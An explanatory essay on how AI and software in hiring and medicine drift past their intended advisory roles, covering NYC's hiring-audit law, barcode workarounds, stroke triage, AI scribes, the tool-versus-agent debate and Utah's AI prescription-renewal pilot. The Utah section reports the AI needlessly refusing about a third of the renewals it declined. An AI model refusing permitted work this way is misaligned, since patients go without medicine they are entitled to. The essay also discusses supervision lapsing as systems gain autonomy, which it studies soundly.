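New York City tried to make an employer's reliance on a tool part of the definition of a regulated tool. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and gender bias every year, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

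The city's rules define the phrase narrowly. A tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that treats the output as one of several equal criteria does not have to commission an audit.

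Suppose a recruiter receives 2,000 applications ranked by AI score and has time to read 100. The employer may regard the score as one factor among several, because the recruiter weighs experience and references before inviting anyone to an interview, but the score was the only factor for the 1,900 applicants whose applications nobody read. The employer decides which description to apply, and applicants cannot see how much weight the score received.

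In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded to the law. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, some may have concluded that their tool did not substantially assist their decisions, and others may have ignored their duties. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because the law does not require employers to publish their reasons for considering themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

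The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American discrimination cases often use a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results could have decided that the law did not apply to them.

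The AI Act's documentation and registration duties address part of this problem because they create a record of each provider's claim to an exemption, but authorities still have to check the claims. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that state auditors had found at least 17 possible violations of New York City's Local Law 144 among 32 companies. City officials had reviewed the same companies and found one apparent violation.

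## How users depart from the designed role

A law that depends on a tool's role works only if someone finds out how people use the tool. By the early 2000s, researchers were studying how hospital staff used software, and they found that staff often used it in ways its designers had not expected.

Safety researchers call the designers' picture of a job "work as imagined" and the daily practice "work as done", terms that the Danish researcher Erik Hollnagel made popular. In work as imagined, the batteries are charged, there are enough staff and patients come one at a time. A low-autonomy role is also work as imagined, in which the doctor reads the suggestion, thinks about the patient and then decides. The third premise of the argument for such roles holds only if work as done comes close to this.

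Users can depart from a design through errors, workarounds and repurposing. Suppose prescribing software calculates doses for adults and requires the doctor to open the patient's allergy list before signing. A doctor who types 80 milligrams instead of 8 has made an error. A doctor who opens the allergy list and closes it without reading it, just to get to the signature, is using a workaround. A doctor who uses the calculator for a child is repurposing it.

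In the earlier formula, closing the allergy list unread lowers the catch rate *c* because it removes a check. Using the adult calculator for a child's dose raises *q*, the share of uses outside the role, where nobody has tested how often the software is wrong. A clearer label may help a doctor who doesn't know the calculator is for adults, but it won't help one who knows what the allergy list is for and closes it forty times a day.

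### A stock list used as a dosing guide

Computerised prescribing replaces handwritten drug orders with entries on a screen. By 2005, published studies had reported that it cut medication errors by as much as 81%, but few researchers had looked for errors it might cause. For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues looked for such errors at a 750-bed American teaching hospital. They interviewed staff, ran five focus groups and followed doctors and nurses at work. They then surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who regularly used the system.

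Researchers found 22 ways in which drug-ordering software made medication errors more likely. One involved a display that worked as designed. When a doctor ordered a drug, the screen listed the unit sizes the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams, the pharmacy might stock only 10-milligram tablets, because staff could combine them. Some junior doctors saw "10 mg", assumed it was the usual dose or the smallest effective one, and ordered that amount.

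Over the previous three months, 73% of the junior doctors had used the display to work out a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed, and 82% had used it to find the range of doses. About two-fifths did so at least a few times a week. They were treating an inventory as clinical advice, many of them probably without knowing it. Nobody had tested the list as a dosing guide because it wasn't intended as one.

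The hospital required the nurses to record each dose as they gave it, which meant stopping the round, finding a free terminal, logging in and entering each drug separately. The nurses reported that they instead recorded up to 60% of doses later, often at the end of the shift. Many junior doctors knew this and asked the nurse when the timing of a drug mattered. A program that takes dose times from the record cannot check them with the nurse.

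The software also shifted allergy checking from doctors to pharmacists without anyone deciding that it should. It displayed allergy warnings only after the doctor had placed an order. Junior doctors said this encouraged them to leave the checking to the pharmacists, who reviewed every order and rejected about 4%.

Koppel and colleagues studied one hospital and asked doctors what they had done and seen. They did not count injured patients or compare the software with paper prescribing, which also produces errors. Critics replied that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital had since stopped using it. That is a fair objection to generalizing about all prescribing software, but a weaker one to the finding about the stock list, because a modern screen can also show a number where a doctor expects advice.

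### Barcodes on the doorframe

Hospitals use barcodes to check that the right patient gets the right drug. The nurse scans the drug and then the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the doctor's orders. This check comes just before the patient receives the drug, when hardly anyone else can catch a mistake.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used such systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff and sat in on hospital meetings. One hospital had also mapped 202 ways that giving medication could go wrong, 92 of which involved the barcode system. The researchers identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, including dead batteries, lost wireless connections, torn labels and barcodes covered by stickers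 reminding nurses to scan them.

Copied wristband barcodes show how a workaround can defeat a check while seeming to satisfy it. The designers expected nurses to wheel a computer to the bedside and scan the band on the patient's wrist. But some carts were too big for the patients' rooms, and others had to stay in the corridor, plugged in. Wristbands got soaked, smudged or chewed, and scanning one could mean waking the patient. So staff made copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them on doorframes, carts and supply cupboards, or wore them on belt rings and up their sleeves.

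A nurse could now scan the drug and the barcode without going near the patient. When the two matched, the computer recorded a correct administration, although it had checked the drug against a sticker and not against the person in the bed. If the nurse then walked into the wrong room, no alert would sound, and the record would show that the right patient had received the drug.

When a scan failed, the nurse could officially override it by giving a reason. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the drug scan for 10.3% of 307,698 administrations. In more than three-quarters of these cases, they reported only that the barcode would not scan. They overrode the patient scan 4.2% of the time, mostly because the wristband was missing or unreadable.

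These figures do not include scans of copied barcodes, because the system logs them as successful. The researchers learned about the copies by watching nurses and talking to staff. If nurses stopped overriding and scanned copies instead, a manager who looked only at the override rate would conclude that safety had improved.

One of the 15 workarounds is especially relevant to low-autonomy roles because it concerns human approval. For high-risk drugs, hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm the drug, dose and patient. Some nurses used an override to skip this step, and sometimes the second nurse confirmed without looking at the medication, so the record showed two names even though only one nurse had checked.

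The barcode systems were still useful. In a later year, staff at the four hospitals apparently changed the drug or the patient after 23,828 alerts, nearly four for every thousand scans. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how many patients the workarounds harmed. They probably missed some workarounds, because the nurses knew someone was watching and would have tended to follow the rules more closely.

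The problem has continued with newer equipment. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged drug label and copied a replacement from the prescribing system, so scanning the barcode could no longer confirm which drug the nurse had. It also discusses a 2021 observational study by Mulac and colleagues, in which nurses at a Norwegian hospital left 29% of medications and 20% of wristbands unscanned.

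### A triage flag read as a diagnosis

Some AI devices have a role so narrow that it seems hard to exceed. One type checks brain scans for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries that often causes a stroke. It flags suspected cases so that a specialist will look at them sooner. The software changes only the order of the work, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

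In April 2022, the FDA's letter to health-care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, reported that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what these devices were for. The letter reminded them that the devices only prioritise scans and cannot rule out a blockage, and that some don't cover every artery in the brain. It warned that other uses could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The letter didn't count cases of misuse or describe a particular injury, so it is evidence that the regulator saw a problem but not of how common the problem was.

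The flag's content encourages this misuse. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, describe a triage device's output as a yes-or-no indicator of whether the software has flagged the case. If the device looks for only one disease, "flagged" means that the patient may have it. A diagnostic device could produce exactly the same prediction but would come with different instructions about what to do with it.

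Triage devices also don't mark the suspicious spot on the image. This gives the specialist a reason to examine the whole scan, but it leaves a hurried reader with a result and no indication of what to check. The reader can't disregard the flag either. *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* (Zhang, Mattie and colleagues, 2022) calls a recommendation flag "an unavoidable additional data-point" and argues that a wrong one can tip a decision towards delay.

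Stroke care adds time pressure, because brain cells die while the team decides. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal attributes any over-reliance on AI to conscientious teams having very little time. The neurologists and surgeons on these teams know the brain's vessels well, but they may not study the scan as closely as a radiologist would. To follow a small artery, they have to scroll back and forth through many slices, sometimes on a phone in a brightly lit room. If no alert has arrived and nothing looks wrong on the phone, they can easily conclude that there is no blockage.

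That conclusion is often unsafe. In *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence*, Kunst et al. (2023) tested two cleared devices on 1,346 emergency scans, one device at each of two stroke centres. The table shows the share of blockages each device detected as more arteries were counted.

| Arteries included | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's own figure | 97% | 87.8% |
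| Internal carotid and first part of the middle cerebral artery | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| The same, plus the next branches of the middle cerebral artery | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| All the major arteries near the base of the brain | 59.9% | 59.4% |

The maker's figure for Hospital A covers the internal carotid and middle cerebral arteries, while the maker of Hospital B's software didn't specify which arteries its figure covered. A doctor who took the lack of an alert to mean that no major artery was blocked would miss about four blockages in ten. At Hospital A, the software produced no result for 79 of the 704 scans, which a doctor waiting for an alert might not notice.

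The device's error rate is the same in both roles, but a miss has different consequences. If the software only reorders the queue, a scan it fails to flag waits its normal turn, and the radiologist can still find the blockage. If the team takes the lack of a flag to mean there is no blockage, it may stop looking while treatment could still help.

The software still misses more blockages in smaller arteries. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a 2026 review, cites an evaluation in which the software detected 69.2% of blockages in the second part of the middle cerebral artery and over 87.3% in the first. The review also reports false alerts in as many as 20% to 30% of cases, so treating a flag as a diagnosis is risky too.

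These devices are limited mostly by written statements about their use. *AI in imaging*, a review of regulation, quotes typical wording: "not intended to be used as a primary diagnostic device". Regulators learn little from the clearance process about whether doctors respect this limit, because the main study it requires tests the software on its own. The question affects many products. McNamara and colleagues examined 104 cleared AI products for interpreting medical images and found that 59% were triage devices, including all 14 for bleeding inside the skull.

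Better warnings might help somewhat. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts about the documentation for such software. The participants found that warnings about inappropriate use were often vague and easy to overlook, and they wanted specific ones. But a stroke team working at night will not read a product label, and a doctor who knows what the label says may still find it hard to ignore the software's flag.

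### Assistants without a narrow function

Unlike a stroke device with a labeled use, a general-purpose chatbot has no defined clinical task, so the only limit on its role may be an employer's policy. Suppose a practice allows its doctors to use a chatbot for referral letters. A doctor pastes in the notes from a consultation and asks for a letter, then asks whether the notes suggest anything else, and then which test to order first. The chatbot responds to all three requests in the same window, and by the third the doctor is using a writing aid for decision support.

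Many doctors use such tools. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners and found that one in five had used ChatGPT or a similar tool in clinical practice. Of these, 29% had used it to write notes after appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2025, the share had risen to one in four. *How are GPs using AI?* (2025), by the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, found that 28% of 2,108 general practitioners used AI at work, most often for notes and other documentation.

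Use of this kind may break an employer's rules. In January 2026, Wolters Kluwer published a survey of about 500 American health workers and administrators, in which nearly a fifth said they had used an AI tool their organisation had not authorised. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference software to hospitals and benefits if hospitals worry about unauthorised alternatives, so its figure deserves more caution than the British ones.

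All these surveys rely on what people are willing to report. Staff who break a rule have a reason to hide it, while doctors who like new technology may be more likely to answer a survey about AI. A hospital could measure use more directly by counting visits to chatbot sites on its network, but this would miss anyone using a personal phone. Even an exact count would not show what doctors asked or what they did with the answers.

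ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* points out that regulators do not treat tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as medical devices. In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place a return electrode, the pad that carries current out of the body during electrosurgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which could burn a patient.

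According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI tested only general chatbots, not products built for health questions, such as OpenEvidence. The ranking therefore applies to tools that people start using on their own, not to medical AI in general. It reflects the judgment of ECRI's experts and doesn't measure how often chatbots harm patients.

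Unapproved use probably helps some patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with an AI system did better on written cases than doctors without one. But the researchers chose those cases, whereas doctors in practice tend to ask about problems at the edge of their knowledge. Neither the error rate *e*′ nor the catch rate *c*′ is known for this kind of use, and the surveys give only a rough idea of *q*.

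### Notes that become findings

AI scribes such as TORTUS draft consultation notes to save doctors typing. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, and can check it against a fresh memory of what the patient said. Many later readers of the note were not at the consultation, including specialists, emergency doctors, insurers and, increasingly, other software.

Suppose a patient with a cough never mentions chest pain and the doctor doesn't ask. The scribe writes "no chest pain", a phrase that appears in thousands of similar notes, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. A month later, an emergency doctor reads it and assumes a colleague asked about chest pain. The emergency doctor is using the scribe's output for a diagnosis, just as the junior doctors used a stock list for dosing, and has no way to know that the phrase came from the scribe.

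Speech-recognition software can also invent content. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of those inventions were harmful in some way, such as by adding violence or false associations. Whisper dates from 2022, and many of the recordings came from people with a language disorder, so current medical scribes may perform quite differently. But the Associated Press reported in 2024 that one scribe built on Whisper deleted the original audio, so later readers could not check the note against it.

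The clinician's review before signing is therefore the only real check. If clinicians stop checking drafts closely, as participants in the MHRA workshop expected, later readers will trust signed notes as much as before, although a signature will be weaker evidence that a note is accurate. A program that calculates risk scores from the record will also use the invented "no chest pain" in its calculation.

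### The case for departing from the design

Some departures improve care. A nurse who breaks protocol by giving an urgent drug before scanning it may save the patient. Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any of the barcode workarounds. They concluded that workarounds can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and may continue even after repeated reminders of the rules. They argue that following the policy should nearly always be easier than working around it.

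Designers can also learn from workarounds where a system fails. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines after repeated failures, and the makers of the barcode systems changed their hardware and software in response to some of the findings. If a manager had only punished nurses for copying wristbands, the copies would have disappeared, but the carts still wouldn't have fit through the door. Designers can learn only from workarounds that somebody notices, though, and staff who expect punishment will hide them.

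Repurposing is an accepted practice in medicine. Once a regulator has approved a drug for one condition, doctors may generally prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. Children would often go untreated without it, because companies have tested many drugs only on adults. The same freedom extends to devices. *FDA advises on intended use of software* (McCarty, 2022), a report on the stroke letter, notes that clinicians may still use medical products outside the labelled indication. The letter reminded doctors of the software's purpose but did not forbid other uses.

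*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that off-label use made up 21% of American office prescribing of common drugs in 2001. About 73% of these off-label uses had little or no scientific support. The precedent shows that medicine tolerates repurposing, but it is much weaker evidence that the results are good.

Researchers can test a new use of AI before doctors rely on it. *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs* (Gotkine, 2024) reports a Danish study of chest X-rays from 1,961 adults at four hospitals. Plesner and colleagues found that an AI tool could identify X-rays with nothing wrong on them, a use outside its label, with no more critical misses than radiologists made. The study measured how far doctors could trust the tool's all-clear. A stroke team assumes it can trust an all-clear when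 it treats the absence of an alert as reassuring.

*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot, at a clinic in Singapore, designed to let family doctors act on an X-ray the AI classifies as normal before a radiologist has read it. The clinic first lowered the threshold for flagging an X-ray, so that the software would miss fewer abnormalities. A radiologist still reads every image by the next day, and the clinic can call patients back.

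In just over ten weeks of 2025, the software classified 177 of 587 X-rays as normal. In the earlier validation, about 9% of the X-rays it classified as normal had an abnormality. If the same rate held in the clinic, about 15 of the 177 had one, and the radiologist had a chance to find them the next day. This design suits only conditions in which a day's delay does little harm, which rules out stroke.

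Even with these safeguards, the doctors at the clinic were divided. Some liked being able to send healthy patients home sooner, while others saw no reason to change how they worked. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) also found differing opinions in a British pilot survey of 42 people, mostly patients and health professionals. One respondent worried that rules might restrict professionals' freedom to use their own judgment. Another warned that inexperienced users would use AI to act beyond their competence, and that there was no way to control this.

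### What the drug comparison lacks

An AI model's accuracy on one task may reveal very little about its accuracy on another, whereas a drug's approval provides some evidence that carries over to a new use. If trials have shown how often a pill damages the liver at a given dose, a doctor who prescribes that dose for another disease already knows something about its risks.

Mingels and colleagues cite INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed treatment intended to cure them. When another group used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, its recommendations were inadequate. The tool may have been good at its original task, but it was built on data from patients who had already been treated and was now being applied to patients who had not.

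A drug also stays the same from year to year, while a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. A doctor who has found a chatbot reliable on drug interactions for six months may be relying on experience with an earlier model.

Most importantly, a prescription leaves a record. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, used these records to measure the risk of off-label prescribing among 46,021 patients in Quebec. Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on drugs prescribed off-label, compared with 12.5 on drugs prescribed for an approved use. Off-label uses without strong scientific evidence accounted for the excess, with a rate of 21.7. The rate for off-label uses with strong evidence was 13.2, not significantly different from that for approved uses.

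The finding is more useful to doctors than a general warning because it separates the off-label uses that are about as safe as approved ones from those that are not. The researchers could make this distinction because the clinics' electronic record system had doctors enter the reason for each prescription. Ordinary records list the drug but often not the reason, so the researchers could not have used them to reliably tell off-label uses from approved ones.

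When a doctor asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses, the patient's record usually contains only the diagnosis, in the doctor's name, with no sign of the question, the answer or the model. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, a reviewer will see a doctor's mistake, and even if a thousand doctors make the same mistake on the same chatbot's advice, the mistakes will look unrelated.

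## How organisations and vendors widen a role

A doctor who uses an adult dosing calculator for a child widens the software's role for one patient. A hospital or software company can widen it for everyone at once by shortening the review, switching on a new function or letting the system act alone. Such changes conflict with the fourth premise of the argument for low-autonomy roles, which is that the role stays as it was set.

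Organisations should widen some AI roles. Suppose a hospital has doctors check every discharge letter that its AI drafts. After a year, the hospital compares a thousand drafts with the corrected versions, finds hardly any serious errors in the routine ones, and decides to send those out unchecked. This is promotion, in which someone responsible for the system decides to widen its role based on new evidence about the wider role. Role creep can lead to the same result without a decision. The doctors spend a little less time on each letter every month until they sign without reading, and nobody can say when that became the practice.

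An organisation that wants to widen a system's role needs evidence of how the system would perform in the wider role. A year without complaints while doctors checked every letter shows only that the software and the doctors were safe together. If the software gets 5% of letters wrong and doctors catch 95% of those errors, one letter in 400 goes out wrong with the checks and one in 20 without them. The hospital could have predicted this increase from how often doctors corrected the letters, but not from the lack of complaints.

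### How a role widens without a decision

People tend to trust a system after uneventful use sooner than the evidence justifies. If a system has gone through *n* independent uses without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 such uses, a hospital ward can rule out only failure rates above about 1%, which is not very reassuring for a task like prescribing. Most people relax well before then. Compared with new users, experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more often let it act without asking for approval.

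Errors that nobody notices also get counted as uneventful use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. In some of them, supervision had lapsed while the system was still performing as expected. The paper sorts the incidents into 12 kinds of failure and reports every kind at both low and high autonomy. Public databases favour dramatic cases, so the collection can't show how often supervision lapses.

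Workload can grow to fill the time that software saves. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day for 15 minutes each and spends another five minutes writing each note. An AI scribe drafts the notes, and checking a draft takes two minutes, so the doctor saves an hour. The clinic then books four more patients. Their visits take up the whole hour, so the doctor still has 40 minutes for checking but now has 24 notes to check instead of 20. The time for each check falls from 120 seconds to 100, although nobody decided that 100 seconds was enough. The safety researcher David Woods calls this tendency the law of stretched systems, meaning that organisations use an improvement to do more work until the slack is gone.

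Vendors widen roles by adding functions to products their customers already have. A company whose software already listens to consultations and reads patient records can add a feature fairly cheaply and charge more for it. The customer probably examined the product most carefully before buying it, so a feature that arrives in a later update may reach staff before any committee has discussed it.

Competition can widen a role even if everyone involved has doubts. A clinic that reviews every draft spends more staff time than a rival that doesn't, and a product that often requires approval looks slow in a sales demonstration. A manager may reduce review without believing it is safe to do so, because they expect other organisations to reduce it anyway.

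### Rasmussen's model of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how such pressures combine in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving in a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures push the work towards the accident boundary. Safety campaigns push it back, but they usually don't last as long.

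The movement is hard to notice because dangerous work usually has several layers of protection. If one person skips a check, another check normally prevents the accident, so the only visible effect is saved time. Rasmussen's examples include the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. People in different parts of the business had made decisions that seemed reasonable for their own part, and none of them could see how little protection remained.

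Review of AI output works similarly. The junior doctors in Koppel's prescribing study left allergy checks to the pharmacists, which was safe as long as the pharmacists didn't also rely on the doctors. When a doctor skims an AI-drafted order because a pharmacist will see it, and the pharmacist trusts the order because a doctor signed it, both can be following habits that have always worked.

Rasmussen's model predicts the direction of drift but not its speed, and after an accident an investigator can nearly always find some drift to blame. The model also needs adjusting for AI, because the accident boundary moves. If a new version makes a fifth as many errors, a shorter review may be just as safe. If the vendor adds a function or the clinic starts treating sicker patients, the same review may no longer be enough. Staff cannot detect either change through their routine work. Rasmussen recommended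 making the boundary visible to the people who work near it, which for AI means regularly measuring the error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### The dispute over tool AI

Long before anyone had a capable AI to restrict, people argued about whether an advisory role could last. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that the group neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.

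Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or ask for another. He thought developers could build even very advanced AI this way, and that people could use such a tool to study whether an agent would be safe. He also considered that a team might build an agent to gain power over its rivals. He thought that team would be knowingly ignoring the common-sense rule against letting a computer act until they are very sure it will help.

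In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued on economic grounds that firms that let their systems act will outperform firms that don't, because a person who must approve each step is slow and expensive, and contributes less as the system improves. In stock trading, an extreme case, a person who reviewed each trade would be far too late.

His other argument is that a system that can act learns to do even advisory work better, because it can choose which data to collect, run experiments and decide where to use its computing time. If both arguments are right, the disadvantage of restricting a system to advice grows every year, and only an outside force can maintain the restriction.

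Evidence from software development since 2025 mostly supports Branwen. When GitHub Copilot launched in 2021, it suggested the next lines of code, which the programmer could accept or ignore. In February 2025 GitHub introduced an agent mode that edits several files, runs the code and corrects its own errors. In May it added an agent that completes assigned tasks and submits the changes for review. An agent that can run its code finds mistakes that a system limited to suggestions cannot. Leading AI developers also use reinforcement learning to train their models on such tasks, in which the model acts and receives feedback, as one would expect from the learning argument.

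The claim that people contribute little is true only for some tasks. In the experiment by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored much higher than doctors who used it, but the critical-care doctors in the sepsis experiment did much better than the system advising them. Branwen's argument becomes stronger wherever AI becomes better at a task than the people reviewing its work.

Branwen's prediction that agents will displace tools has held up better in some fields than in others. In Anthropic's study of agents in practice, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agent activity. Programmers can test code and undo most changes, so mistakes do little harm. British general practitioners, by contrast, still use AI mostly for notes and other documents. Medical law allows only licensed people to prescribe, so a company cannot win customers by selling an AI that prescribes. Such rules are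 the outside force that Branwen's argument requires, although companies can press governments to relax them.

GitHub could add an agent to the same product as its advisory tool instead of replacing the tool. On Karnofsky's own description, a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, and vendors now offer that step as a setting. An update or a menu option may therefore be enough to turn a customer's tool into an agent.

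### AI scribes

One widely used AI medical scribe shows how much a role can widen in five years. Nuance introduced Dragon Ambient eXperience in 2020 to record consultations and draft notes, which a human reviewer at Nuance corrected before the doctor saw them. In 2023 the company, by then part of Microsoft, released a version that used GPT-4 and sent the draft to the doctor within seconds, with no reviewer in between. In March 2025 Microsoft announced a successor, Dragon Copilot, which can also prepare orders from the conversation, look up medical information and write referral letters.

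Other vendors have moved in the same direction. In August 2025 Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use, announced a built-in scribe that drafts notes and queues orders for the doctor to approve. Several scribes also suggest billing codes. A hospital can easily see the extra income from better coding, but a wrong diagnosis code may stay in the record. Other software can then use it to calculate the patient's risk.

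The doctor still signs everything, so the scribe formally remains in a low-autonomy role, but the signature now covers prescription orders as well as notes. Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the software transcribes it as "fifty". When the scribe only wrote notes, the doctor entered the prescription separately, from memory, so the pharmacist would still receive the right dose. If the scribe also prepares the order, the note and the order both list fifty. A doctor who compares them finds that they match, because both came from the same mistake.

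New functions can also change a product's legal status. Mukherjee, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Traffic Light Coding System for Engaging With AI in Surgery* that Australian law treats scribes as medical devices only if they perform other functions. They warn that "functionality creep" in successive versions can blur the line between low-risk and medium-risk software. Later in 2025, Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, warned that some scribes were proposing diagnoses or treatments that the doctor had not mentioned, which brings them under device law.

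Microsoft and Epic deliberately added these functions, but each hospital still has to decide whether they are safe to use there. The same update can therefore be a promotion in one hospital and role creep in another. A hospital promotes the scribe if it keeps the ordering function off until it has tested how often its doctors catch a wrong order. The role creeps if the function appears and doctors start using it without the hospital having made that decision.

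### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried to widen an AI's role openly and in stages. The law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain rules so that a company can test a product. Doctronic, a telehealth company, has offered AI prescription renewals under this programme since January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) puts the price at $4.

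Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI, for 12 months, to renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If something looks complicated or contradictory, it has to pass the case to a doctor.

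| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only phase 1 is a low-autonomy role, because in phase 2 the patient may have taken the drug before a doctor looks at the decision. Public accounts of the terms differ. Nonalgorithmic reports that doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a phase 2 in which the company reviews only 10% of cases.

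On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and promised that phase 2 would begin only after "consistent safety" in phase 1. The doctor's review is a good reason to let phase 1 continue, but it is not evidence that the AI would be safe without that review.

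In an update after about three months, on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways that a hostile user might exploit the system, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Doctronic's results for the first five months look good at first glance. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

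The 97% figure is less informative than the 91%. A second doctor reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, and could approve them, so the extra review could only raise the score. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about something important.

Missing information is a concern with these drugs. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Patients on levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, need regular blood tests. The AI is supposed to ask whether patients have had the tests, but a patient who has may not know that the result was abnormal.

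The review also found that the AI could be too cautious. It declined to renew prescriptions in 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This could help patients who would otherwise go without their medicine. But the tuned system would differ somewhat from the one the doctors reviewed, and its additional approvals would be in the cases that had been hardest for it.

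*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic hoped to switch to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. In August the pilot was still in phase 1. By then the state had begun an independent review and set up a working group with the licensing board.

From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to figures published in October and reported by Nonalgorithmic, which cites the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Two reviewing doctors both disagreed with the AI over safety concerns in 13 cases, but calculating an error rate would require the number of renewals they reviewed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state. The pilot ends in early January 2027 unless the state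 extends it, assuming the 12 months run from 6 January, the date the licensing board gives for the agreement.

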